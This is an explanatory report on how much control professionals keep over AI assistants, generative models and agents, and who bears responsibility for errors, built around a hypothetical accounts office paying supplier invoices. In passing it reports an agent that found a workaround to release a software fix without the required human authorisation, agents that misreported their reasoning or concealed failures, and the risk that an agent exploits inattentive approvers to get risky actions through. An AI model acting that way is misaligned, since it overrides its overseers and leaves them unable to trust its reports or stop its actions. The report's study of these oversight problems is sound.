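# Human control and responsibility for errors when professionals use AI assistants, generative models and autonomous agents

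## Assistants, generative models and agents: what each leaves to the person

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) in professional work is the extent to which a person decides, checks or can stop what an AI system does. It matters for responsibility for errors because we usually hold people accountable for things they had some say in. How much say they have depends a good deal on whether the AI is an assistant, a generative model or an agent.

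An assistant, which vendors often call a copilot, offers suggestions while a person does the task and decides each step. A generative model, as the term is used here, produces a whole draft, such as a report, a contract or a piece of code, which a person judges and then uses or rejects. A person gives an agent a goal and supervises while it plans the steps and carries them out with tools that change things outside the conversation, such as files, databases or bank accounts. Most current assistants and agents also run on generative models, so "generative model" describes a use rather than a separate technology.

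A hypothetical accounts office that pays 1,000 supplier invoices a week uses an assistant, a generative model and an agent. When a clerk enters an invoice, the assistant proposes an account code, which classifies the cost as stationery or repairs, for example, and the clerk keeps it or types another. On Fridays the generative model drafts the weekly payment report, which the finance manager reads, corrects and sends. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record and, if they match, instructs the bank to pay. A wrong code stays in the ledger until somebody corrects it, and a wrong sentence in the report has no effect until somebody believes it, but by the time anyone notices a wrong payment, the money has gone. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), makes the same distinction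 between generative AI, which mostly produces material for a human to act on, and agents, which act themselves.

### One model, several forms

These tools also differ in how much the person sees along the way. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) examined 22 products and research prototypes built on large language models, the text-producing models behind most current AI tools, and noted where each lets its user influence the work. In a chat, users can react to each answer. A typical copilot works out what the user wants, performs one operation in the host program, such as a spreadsheet, and shows the result, which the user can keep or change. With coding agents, which write and run software, Weber found that users had control over the final result only. The survey is one person's reading, largely of vendors' own documentation,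 and Weber does not claim that it shows how common each arrangement is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) instead describes users who must approve one request after another while the agent works. Both arrangements exist, so the supervision that an agent leaves to the person can amount to a great deal or almost nothing.

What a tool leaves to the person depends on more than its underlying language model. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) asked 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, to solve problems both with it and with OpenHands, a coding agent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the agent and was also one of the models they could choose in Copilot's chat panel. With Copilot, the students ran the commands and set up the software environment themselves. OpenHands did this for them, and they spent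 most of their effort overseeing it while it corrected its own code. They solved 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with the assistant, and a correct solution took 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 with the assistant. However, 55% said they understood the assistant's output better, although that difference was not statistically significant.

These figures come from a small group of participants in the spring of 2025 who had never used a coding agent. Three of the study's four authors had ties to All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. Participants could also pick other models in Copilot, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of form. It does show that the same model can be used in two products that leave the user quite different work.

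Many products now mix the forms. GitHub explained the name Copilot by saying that the product is not an autopilot and that developers should review generated code before running it. GitHub has since added an agent mode, which Weber groups with the coding agents. A product's name is therefore weak evidence of what its user controls. Similarly, in the invoice office, software that suggests account codes may post them by itself after a change of settings, which changes the clerk's job even though the office has bought nothing new.

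### In, on and out of the loop

A second vocabulary describes the person's position relative to a decision, and much of its history lies in the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command (human in the loop), those that fire under the oversight of an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that fire without any human input (out of the loop). The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, applied the same three categories to business. Its example of a human out of the loop is Grab, a ride-hailing company whose software allocates over 5,000 trips a minute, too many for anyone to review one by one.

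*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the spatial metaphor, which is little help in doubtful cases, with a question about causes: would the system produce its result if the person did nothing? If it would not, the person is a gate and is in the loop. If it would, but the person could step in and change the result, the person is a switch and is on the loop. Suppose the payment agent prepares a payment and waits for the clerk to approve it. The clerk is in the loop, however routine the approval has become. If the agent instead queues the day's payments for four o'clock and the clerk can pull any of them before then, the clerk is on the loop, and every payment goes through if the clerk does nothing. If the agent pays at once and nobody can stop the transfer, the clerk is out of the loop.

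An auditor who reviews last week's payments cannot stop any of them, so no human was in or on the loop for those payments in the PDPC's sense. Baum and Laux nevertheless count such a review as a delayed form of being on the loop, because the auditor can change how the system treats later invoices. That is a fair description of the process as a whole, but the review comes too late to help a supplier whose money has already gone elsewhere.

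The labels apply to individual steps rather than whole systems. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that waits for the driver's consent before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The payment agent could likewise match invoices with nobody watching, queue small payments so that a person can veto them, and hold large ones until a person approves them.

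The term "human in the loop" is used in different ways. For the PDPC, it means that a person keeps full control while the AI only recommends. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) calls that arrangement "AI in the loop" and reserves "human in the loop" for systems in which the AI drives the decisions and calls on people selectively. An office policy that promises a human in the loop could mean either, so it is safer to write down which step waits for which person.

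### Automation bias

A person can be in the right position to exercise control and still exercise very little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when it is wrong. After seeing the assistant propose the correct code for forty invoices in a row, the clerk presses Enter on the forty-first, where the code is wrong. In a position paper that gathers earlier research on automation bias, Mitchell and colleagues also describe a related effect, anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

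The bias operates under different conditions in each form. The clerk can compare the proposed code with the invoice open next to it. The manager reading the weekly report often has no single correct answer to check against, as Mitchell and colleagues observe of generated drafts in general, and nothing on the page shows that a paragraph about disputed invoices is missing. An agent's user has a further difficulty, because they want the invoices paid by Friday but are also supposed to interrupt the payments if necessary.

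Baum and Laux define oversight as requiring a prepared person who can monitor the system, intervene and substantially reduce its risks, so presence in the loop is not enough. Someone who must click "approve" before each payment goes through, but does so without judging any of them, is not overseeing the payments, even though none can happen without that click. Human Rights Watch earlier made a similar point about weapons whose operators supervise them so little that the human is effectively out of the loop.

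### Autonomy and range of action

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish an agent's autonomy from how much it can do, although discussions of agents often treat the two as the same. They define autonomy as the extent to which designers build an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The agent's range of action, which they call agency, depends chiefly on its tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may work through large volumes of sums all day in the background of an application with nobody watching, so it has high autonomy despite its tiny range. Another agent may have many tools but little autonomy because it asks its user before each step.

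To show that autonomy is a choice, Feng and colleagues sketch five versions of one imaginary agent, each more autonomous than the last, with the same model, tools, computer and research question. At the low end, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms and summarises what the user is reading. Further up, the agent plans and does the research, and the user can comment or pause it but can no longer take over the work. Feng and colleagues did not test these versions, and they grant that a system's capability may influence its autonomy. But a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy by their definition.

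In the invoice office, a program that codes all 1,000 invoices overnight is highly autonomous, but it can write only to the account-code field, so at worst the staff spend a week correcting wrong codes. An agent that can reach the bank, the supplier records and the company's e-mail could do far more harm even if it asks before every step, because a single careless approval could cause it. The IMDA paper lists autonomy and access to tools separately for a similar reason. Less human intervention raises the risk of unexpected behaviour and can blur who is accountable for it, while the range of tools usually determines how much damage a malfunction does.

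The office can therefore set both what the agent is permitted to do and which of its actions need a clerk's approval. A manager who worries about fraud can remove the agent's permission to change suppliers' bank details, which requires no extra approvals. If the manager adds approvals but leaves every permission in place, the only safeguard is the clerk's attention, which automation bias weakens.

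### Four senses of responsibility

When a payment goes wrong, the question "who is responsible?" can have several correct answers. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which builds on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, distinguishes four senses of the word. Causal responsibility means having been a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the main one. The paper suggests testing whether something was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Role responsibility means having the task or duty that goes with a position. Moral responsibility, in the sense of deserving blame, requires that the person was a cause, could have acted otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of the care owed to others. Legal liability means that the law can punish someone or make them pay,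 under conditions that vary by branch of law.

Software can cause an outcome and can be given a task. Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot be blameworthy, because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does, or liable, because it is not a legal person. A company is a legal person and can be liable.

Suppose Norfield Print sends an invoice, and the agent matches it to the record of another supplier, Norfield Paints, and pays the wrong firm. The software would normally have held the payment because the names differ, but the finance manager had switched that check off to clear a backlog, despite a clerk's warning. The same clerk has to read the day's payment list before the four o'clock bank run. The list holds about 200 of the week's 1,000 payments and arrives at half past three, which leaves the clerk about nine seconds for each.

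The agent's false match and the manager's decision about the check both contributed to the error, and arguably so did the clerk's failure to spot the line. The clerk had a duty to inspect the list but could hardly have done so in the time available, and one of Porter and colleagues' criteria for a proper role is that its holder can fulfil it in practice. Most of the blame belongs to the manager, who had the warning and the power to act on it. The company has a contract with Norfield Print and is in breach if the payment arrives late, even though the company's directors had never heard of the setting.

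The four senses are only loosely connected. Causing a harm does not by itself make someone blameworthy, and neither does having a duty to prevent it. In common law countries, an employer can be liable for a wrong that an employee commits, which lawyers call vicarious liability. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, notes that a party can be responsible in this way without having contributed to the cause. Porter and colleagues list causation among the conditions of liability, but the two statements are compatible if the cause is the employee's conduct and the employer is liable for it.

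Small changes to the story would change who is to blame, but Norfield Print would still be owed its money. If the list had held twenty payments and the clerk had approved them without looking closely while on the telephone, much of the fault would be the clerk's. If the check had been on, everyone had taken care, and the agent had still gone wrong in a way that nobody could have foreseen, perhaps no one would deserve blame, a possibility that philosophers call a responsibility gap.

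## Finding out how much control a person has in practice

An office can learn little from a clerk's job description about whether the clerk could have stopped a wrong payment. It can get a quick first answer from the scales that engineers and researchers have used since the 1970s to grade how work is divided between people and machines. For a fuller answer, it needs to ask about the particular person and step, and that answer can become outdated when somebody changes a setting.

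### Five roles for the user of an agent

Feng and colleagues define five levels of agent autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They imagine a user asking a research agent at each level for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents on a computer it shares with the user.

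At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report on request, and completes lines of code once the user starts analysing the data. It carries out only what the user has requested or approved. Copilots are usually at this level.

At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. The agent reads and summarises reports, while the user forms hypotheses and analyses the data. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. The user can also take over the agent's work at any time, for instance after noticing that it has cited papers that do not exist.

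At level 3, the agent plans and works for long stretches, and the user acts as a consultant. In a research project, for example, the agent asks which areas of the literature to explore further and checks its references with the user. If the user says it is too early for data analysis, the agent drops that step. The user can comment, pause the agent and have it redo earlier work, but may be unable to edit its output or take over, so the user's influence depends on how well the agent follows their messages.

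At level 4, the user is an approver, and the agent contacts them only when it can't continue alone or isn't allowed to. Before the work starts, the user lists the actions that need approval, such as getting past a login screen. The agent shows its plan without inviting comment, chooses the datasets itself, and asks the user for a password or for consent to a consequential action. Near the end, it proposes a casual, bullet-pointed report and waits for a yes or no, whereas at level 3 it might ask what the user wants from the report.

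At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent independently turns the request into a finished report with figures. The user can read a log of the agent's activity but cannot correct anything, and the only control is an emergency switch that shuts the agent down.

An approver may have little more control than an observer. Feng and colleagues point out that if a user can let a risky action through with a simple approval, the agent poses much the same risk as one that needs no approval at all. They also list three unsolved problems at level 4, where the user is an approver. Users may approve actions without looking at them. An agent whose aims conflict with the user's may exploit that inattention to get risky actions approved. An agent may also fail to recognise which actions are consequential, and so not submit them for approval.

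### Older scales and what they add

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, while studying remote-controlled underwater vehicles. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* says they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and never meant the levels as design guidance. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto it before acting. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, then informs the person always (7), only if asked (8) or only if it decides to (9). At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

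The upper levels specify whether the person finds out what the system has done, which the five user roles leave vague. A clerk at level 7 can telephone the bank within minutes of a wrong payment, while a clerk at level 9 may first hear of it from the supplier.

A single number can also fail to show that some functions are more automated than others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore separated four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A clerk who must approve the payment agent's actions still makes the choice, but relies on the agent's work if the agent also collected and compared the documents. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes a scale for AI in software security that covers only choosing and doing,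 so the scale would not show this reliance.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5, and some laws tie liability to the grades. The scale specifies the conditions in which the automation works and the person's duty to take over. At level 2 the driver must supervise constantly. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when alerted. At level 4 the driver never has to take over within those conditions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reproduces Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's adaptation of the scale for AI agents, in which a highly autonomous system does every task alone in certain circumstances and a person oversees it in the rest. The payment agent could work this way, paying established suppliers on its own below a set amount and referring all other payments to the clerk.

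The American Medical Association classifies medical AI by how much of the intellectual work it does. Assistive software detects relevant data, and augmentative software analyses or measures it. A physician interprets the results of both. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion itself.

Many scales are in use, so a level number is only informative if the reader knows which scale it comes from. At level 4 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer suggests an option. At level 4 of Feng's, the user approves consequential actions. At level 4 in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, the machine acts and tells people afterwards or not at all. Role names vary too. On another scale that Lassiter and Bent reproduce, the "consultant" is the AI rather than the user.

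Shneiderman (2020) objects to scales that run from human control to computer automation because he treats the two as separate dimensions. He argues that designers should seek high levels of both. For example, an agent might pay 1,000 invoices a week unaided but let the manager set limits, see the reason for any match, and recall any payment before the bank processes it. That agent would be highly automated, and the manager would still have a good deal of control. To find out whether a real product works this way, someone has to look at what its users can do.

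### Six questions to ask

The questions below draw on these scales. It is best to ask them separately for each step and each person. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that people who speak of "the human" often lump together roles that differ in authority, timescale and competence. For example, the clerk who reads the payment list and the manager who sets the matching rules control different things.

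1. Who plans the work? Whoever plans it also decides what to leave out.
2. Who starts each action? If the person went home early, would it happen anyway?
3. What can the person see? Source documents are better evidence than the system's own account. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents misreported their reasoning or concealed failures, and also a study of experienced developers who took an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.
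4. How long does the person have? Divide the time free of other duties by the number of items.
5. Can the person stop or undo it? Stopping one action is different from switching off the whole system, and some people who can see a problem lack permission to do either.
6. Does the person know enough to judge? Mitchell and colleagues mention experienced developers who rely too heavily on an agent when they work in an unfamiliar programming language, so general competence may not be enough.

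The answers should come from the settings, the activity logs and half an hour sitting beside the person as they work, because a written policy shows only what somebody intended. In the invoice office, the answers might look like this.

| Question | Clerk with the account-code assistant | Manager with the drafted report | Clerk with the payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plans? | The clerk, following office procedure | The model selects and orders the material | The agent, within the manager's rules |
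| Who starts the action? | The clerk, by pressing Enter | The manager, by sending the report | The agent; the bank run goes ahead at four o'clock regardless |
| What can they see? | The invoice, next to the code | The text, but not the invoices behind it | One line per payment; the invoices are in another system |
| How long do they have? | As long as the backlog allows | An hour on Friday | 30 minutes for about 200 payments |
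| Can they stop or undo it? | Yes; a later correction is easy | Yes, until it goes out | They can pull a payment before four, but afterwards must ask for the money back |
| Do they know enough? | Yes, for routine purchases | They know the accounts, but perhaps not this week's disputes | They know the regular suppliers, but not always what arrived |

The clerk who uses the assistant is an operator in practice as well as by design, at least while the clerk still reads the invoice. The manager has complete control over the wording of the report but much less over what the model left out. The manager could gain more control, without any change to the software, by asking for a list of the week's disputed invoices before opening the draft.

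The payments clerk has the least control of the three. The agent does not wait for the clerk's approval, though the office may call the clerk an approver, so the arrangement is Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, in which the person has a limited time to veto an action. If it takes a minute to compare a payment with its invoice, the clerk can check 30 of the 200 properly or glance at them all. The manager could make the bank run wait until the clerk clicks "approve all", which would move the clerk from on the loop to in the loop, but the clerk would still have about nine seconds for each payment.

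Feng and colleagues propose an experiment to measure how much help an agent needs. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no user. If it misses a chosen success rate, they let a user approve or reject its actions, then let it consult the user, and so on until it reaches that rate. The result is the least user involvement that produces acceptable work, which may be more than the six questions show a person can really offer. For example, if the payment agent could meet the office's standard only by consulting the payments clerk about every unfamiliar supplier, the clerk would not have time to answer.

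### How settings and habits move the level

In the Norfield case, the manager switched off the name check, which removed a safeguard the clerk had been relying on but left the clerk's official role unchanged. The best evidence of how often this sort of thing happens comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers a period when, by default, the agent asked the user's permission before each action.

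Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step (being "in the loop") to watching and being ready to step in (being "on the loop").

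The rise in interruptions is some evidence that experienced users still pay attention, but weaker evidence that they catch errors. When Anthropic had its model Claude sort the reasons for interrupting, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user wanted to do the next step personally. The figures don't include mistakes that went by without an interruption. Users who reach 750 sessions are the ones who kept using the product, and they may have been more trusting from the start. Nearly all of this is software work, so an accounts office should rely more on the direction of the trend than on the percentages.

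Anthropic found a similar pattern among customers who build their own agents on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. The company suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. However, it could not see whether customers reviewed the actions later.

Users also loosen control through permanent rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves in advance certain shell commands, which are typed instructions that can run programs or delete files. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules broad enough to have the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed. Developers on such a team could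 truthfully tell a manager that they approve the agent's commands, even if they approve only the few that their rules do not cover.

When prompts did appear, users approved 97% of them, but they rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. Anthropic suspects that many people click through the prompts by reflex. The approval rate alone can't confirm this, because most of the commands were probably harmless, but in the company's own experiment most testers also approved a planted dangerous command. The difference between the two rates suggests that these users have more influence over what the agent sets out to do than over how it does it.

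The provider can also change how much control a user has. Anthropic published these figures to justify a new default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of its subscription plans have started in "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action instead of the user and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Users who had chosen another default kept it, but those who had never changed the setting stopped approving individual commands. The level of control can also change during a session, because after three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the software goes back to asking the user. In October Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would get the same default.

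A change in habits can reduce a person's control even when the software stays the same. A payments clerk who starts reading the list on a phone, where only the totals fit, can no longer judge individual payments. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that the certificate should lapse when the agent's tools or surroundings change. Likewise, an office can ask the six questions again after an update, a new permission or a change of staff.

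### What a level can tell a manager

Mitchell and colleagues object that scales of the user's role, including Feng's, overlook the mental demands of each role. An approver has to judge every request as an expert would, foresee unintended effects, follow a plan across several sources, and remember the agent's goal, its current state and what it has already done. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current interfaces do not support these tasks. A collaborator already knows much of this from doing part of the work, while an approver may have to reconstruct it at each prompt, even though approving seems easier than collaborating. The problem is older than AI agents. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs that combined very high responsibility with very little to do.

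The objection is a good reason not to treat a level as a measure of control. It is a weaker objection to the scale itself, because Feng and colleagues set out to describe how designers build an agent to work with its user, and they raise the danger of careless approval themselves. A level describes the opportunities the design gives a person, but whether the person can use them depends on time, information and knowledge.

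Even so, a level sets an upper limit on the user's control, which is useful to know when buying software. If a product makes its user an observer, even a well-trained clerk can't correct one payment without shutting down the agent. If it makes the user an approver, some work will stop whenever nobody is there to answer, so the office must arrange cover for holidays.

A level is a much weaker guide to how much harm an agent can do. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) offer organisations a tool for sorting their agents into three tiers of risk. It uses Feng's level and twelve other scores, including how reversible the agent's actions are and what it has authority to do. An agent goes in the top tier if it is at Level 5 or scores high on any one of the other twelve. A payment agent that waited for the clerk's click every time would score low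 on autonomy, but its authority to carry out transactions would still put it in the top tier.

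## Choosing how much control to keep for a task

Once a manager knows how much control a clerk has over the AI's work, they can decide how much the clerk should have. Requiring the clerk to approve everything is less safe than it looks, because the clerk's attention is limited and minutes spent on a $30 stationery order can't go to a $30,000 building contract.

### What the choice depends on

The choice depends partly on how often the system makes mistakes. The office should measure this on its own invoices, because a vendor's test set may contain few smudged scans or suppliers with similar names. It should also measure error rates separately for new and established suppliers, because an agent that gets 2% of payments wrong overall may be almost perfect with suppliers it has paid for years and wrong one time in ten with new ones.

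The size of the loss and the chance of reversing it also matter. Suppose the average wrong payment is $1,000, the office recovers the money seven times in ten, and chasing it always takes $100 of staff time. The expected loss is $400 per error. An office can sometimes make its losses easier to reverse. IMDA gives the example of a company where agents buy goods and staff review the purchases once a week. The company could negotiate a contractual right to cancel any purchase within that week, although a small firm may lack the bargaining power to get one.

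A review also has to be able to reveal the mistake. A clerk with the purchase order open can see that the supplier's name is wrong. But if someone has forged the delivery record, the clerk can study it carefully and still approve the payment. Calling the warehouse would be more useful.

Finally, the choice depends on volume and speed. Checking 1,000 invoices at three minutes each takes 50 hours, more than a full-time clerk's week. A fast agent can also repeat one mistake, such as a wrong exchange rate, across a whole day's payments before anyone looks at them.

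The risk scores that Liu and colleagues propose cover some of these points, including reversibility and "blast radius", which ranges from a single user to the whole enterprise or the public. But none of the twelve scores measures how often the agent errs or whether a reviewer would notice. The resulting tier therefore indicates how bad a mistake could be better than it indicates whether a clerk's approval would prevent it.

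### When a review pays for itself

A rough calculation needs four quantities. Let *p* be the share of items the system gets wrong, *L* the loss from each error that gets through, *c* the cost of reviewing one item, and *d* the catch rate, which is the share of errors the reviewer stops. Without a review, each item costs the office *pL* on average. With one, it costs *c* plus the loss from errors the reviewer misses, (1 − *d*)*pL*. The review is cheaper if *c* + (1 − *d*)*pL* is less than *pL*, which simplifies to:

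*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*

In other words, the average loss that a review prevents must be greater than what the review costs.

In the invoice office, 2% of the 1,000 weekly invoices go wrong and each error costs $400, so the office loses $8,000 a week without review. A clerk paid $40 an hour takes three minutes to review an invoice, so each review costs $2.

| Arrangement | Cost of reviews | Loss from missed errors | Weekly total |
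|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Review all, catch 90% | $2,000 | $800 | $2,800 |
| Review all, catch 50% | $2,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Review all, catch 25% | $2,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| Review all, catch 13.6% | $2,000 | $6,912 | $8,912 |

The office breaks even at a catch rate of 25%. Below that, it would save money by dropping the review. The 13.6% rate is a real figure, and its source appears later with the evidence on approving agents' actions. The reviews cost $2,000 at every catch rate, so a manager who has never measured the rate cannot tell whether the clerk's work saves the office $5,200 a week or costs it $912. A later section explains how to measure it.

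A poor check can still be worth doing if it is cheap enough. The payments clerk has only nine seconds per invoice, so checking all 1,000 takes two and a half hours and costs $100. If the clerk caught 13.6% of the errors that way, the weekly total would be $7,012, a little better than with no review. But about 17 of the 20 wrong payments would still go out, so the manager should not remove other safeguards because of this check.

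### Graduated oversight

Under graduated oversight, a person authorises significant actions, while routine ones are monitored and a person steps in when something unusual happens. The lawyers and officials whose discussions IMDA summarised thought this could work for agents, because it becomes harder for people to stay meaningfully involved in every step as agents get faster and their work more complex. They were suggesting an untested method, and they did not specify which actions count as significant.

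The formula can help to draw that line. Suppose a more thorough check costs $10 and catches 80% of errors. At an error rate of 2%, the check is worth doing if the expected loss from an error is above $625. If the office recovers 70% of wrong payments and spends $100 pursuing each one, the check is worth doing for payments above $1,750. For new suppliers, where the agent might be wrong 10% of the time, that threshold falls to about $83. The manager could then require approval for large payments and nearly all payments to new suppliers, and let the agent pay the rest while software alerts the clerk to duplicates or sudden price increases.

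The office could also rank the week's invoices by risk and check only the top 100. If those contain 12 of the 20 errors and a clerk catches 80% of them, the clerk will catch between nine and ten. At 15 minutes and $10 per invoice, the reviews take 25 hours and cost $1,000. The remaining errors cost $4,160, for a total of $5,160. A full review that catches half the errors takes 50 hours and has a higher total cost. A full review is still cheaper if it catches more than about 60% of the errors.

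The saving depends on how well the ranking identifies errors. If the top 100 held only two errors, as a random selection would on average, each $10 review would prevent $6.40 of losses and the total would rise to $8,360. The office must also decide whether to review the other 900 invoices, which hold eight errors. Reviewing them at $2 each saves money only if it catches more than 56% of the errors, and a clerk may find it difficult to stay alert when fewer than one invoice in a hundred is wrong.

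An approval requirement must also be hard to get around. IMDA describes an agent that had fixed a software bug and needed the head of engineering to authorise the release. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a workaround and released the fix without his authorisation. In the invoice office, it would be safer for the bank to refuse any large payment the clerk hasn't authorised than to instruct the agent to ask the clerk first.

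### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts the errors a reviewer stops but not the correct payments they hold up by mistake. If the clerk wrongly rejects 1% of the 980 correct invoices, and each rejection costs $100 in phone calls and late fees, the office loses another $980 a week. A full review then breaks even at a catch rate of about 37%, up from 25%.

Rare catastrophes are harder to include. A fraud that takes $2 million once in ten years adds about $3,800 a week to the average loss, nearly half as much again as the ordinary errors, but the office's records would not show it in most years. The average is also a poor guide if a single loss would close the company. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) argue in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that in radiology and bail decisions it may be worth keeping people involved even where AI is cheaper and more accurate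 on average, if they reduce the number of rare but very damaging errors. However, a clerk who clicks through ordinary payments may click through the fraudulent one as well.

An average can hide a severe risk, so Liu and colleagues let a single high score put an agent in the top tier. On their scale of 1 to 3, an agent that scored 3 for irreversible actions and 1 on everything else would average about 1.2, which looks harmless. An office can likewise require approval for every change to a supplier's bank details, whatever the result of the formula.

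The calculation also covers only the office's own losses. If Norfield Print waits three weeks for its money and cannot pay its staff, the $400 includes little of that harm. The manager can add an amount for it, but will see nothing in the office's accounts as a reminder to do so.

Rights do not depend on whether respecting them saves money. If an agent stops dealing with a sole trader because it suspects fraud, the trader has a fair claim to have a person hear their side, even if such hearings cost more than they save. The law also reserves some decisions for people.

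### Does a person with AI do better than either alone?

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered small. A manager who keeps a person involved because people and AI have different strengths therefore can't assume that they will do better together than either would alone.

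The results of combining people with AI varied with which of them was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, the AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people managed 55%, but people who saw the AI's answer reached only 69%. With photographs of birds, the AI scored 73%, people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, although they did not test this explanation. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Results were also worse for choosing among fixed options than for creating content, where the combination had a small advantage that could have been due to chance.

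Those experiments are now mainly of historical interest because most of them used older, non-generative AI. Results were already changing within the collection. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about human oversight of AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

A newer synthesis of experiments with generative AI nevertheless found much the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons measured the AI alone, so the second result rests on much less evidence. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.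 The researchers warn that the agents may have missed studies or copied figures wrongly.

The encouraging result from the bird photographs did not appear in the later paper. Where people were stronger than the AI, adding it brought no gain comparable to the one seen where the AI was stronger. People and AI together did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. This is only an association, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

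*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written diagnostic cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model scored 92% on its own, yet access to it barely improved the physicians' scores. However, working through written cases is very different from treating patients.

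This does not mean that the office should remove the clerk. If the clerk and agent together do worse than the better of the two alone, that is a serious objection only when the office is free to use the better one alone. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, Vaccaro and colleagues accept that the combination should be compared with the person alone, and it usually does better than the person. But a manager who keeps the clerk to make payments more accurate should compare the agent's results with and without the clerk.

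### AI triage in breast screening

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a way of dividing this work between radiologists and AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to double reading or to a procedure in which AI helped decide how many radiologists were needed.

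Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe, in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer ...*, software that gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more. Radiologists were told to read the images before switching on these marks, but they could see the risk score throughout. The researchers deliberately kept the score visible, hoping it would make radiologists more watchful with high-risk images and less prone to false alarms with low-risk ones.

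The AI-supported group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the double-reading group. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, and the share of women recalled for false alarms was almost identical. They often overruled the software, recalling only 39% of women in the highest-risk 1% or so, although they were supposed to recall all of them except those whose findings were obviously false alarms. Hernström and colleagues take this as a sign that radiologists should keep the final decision.

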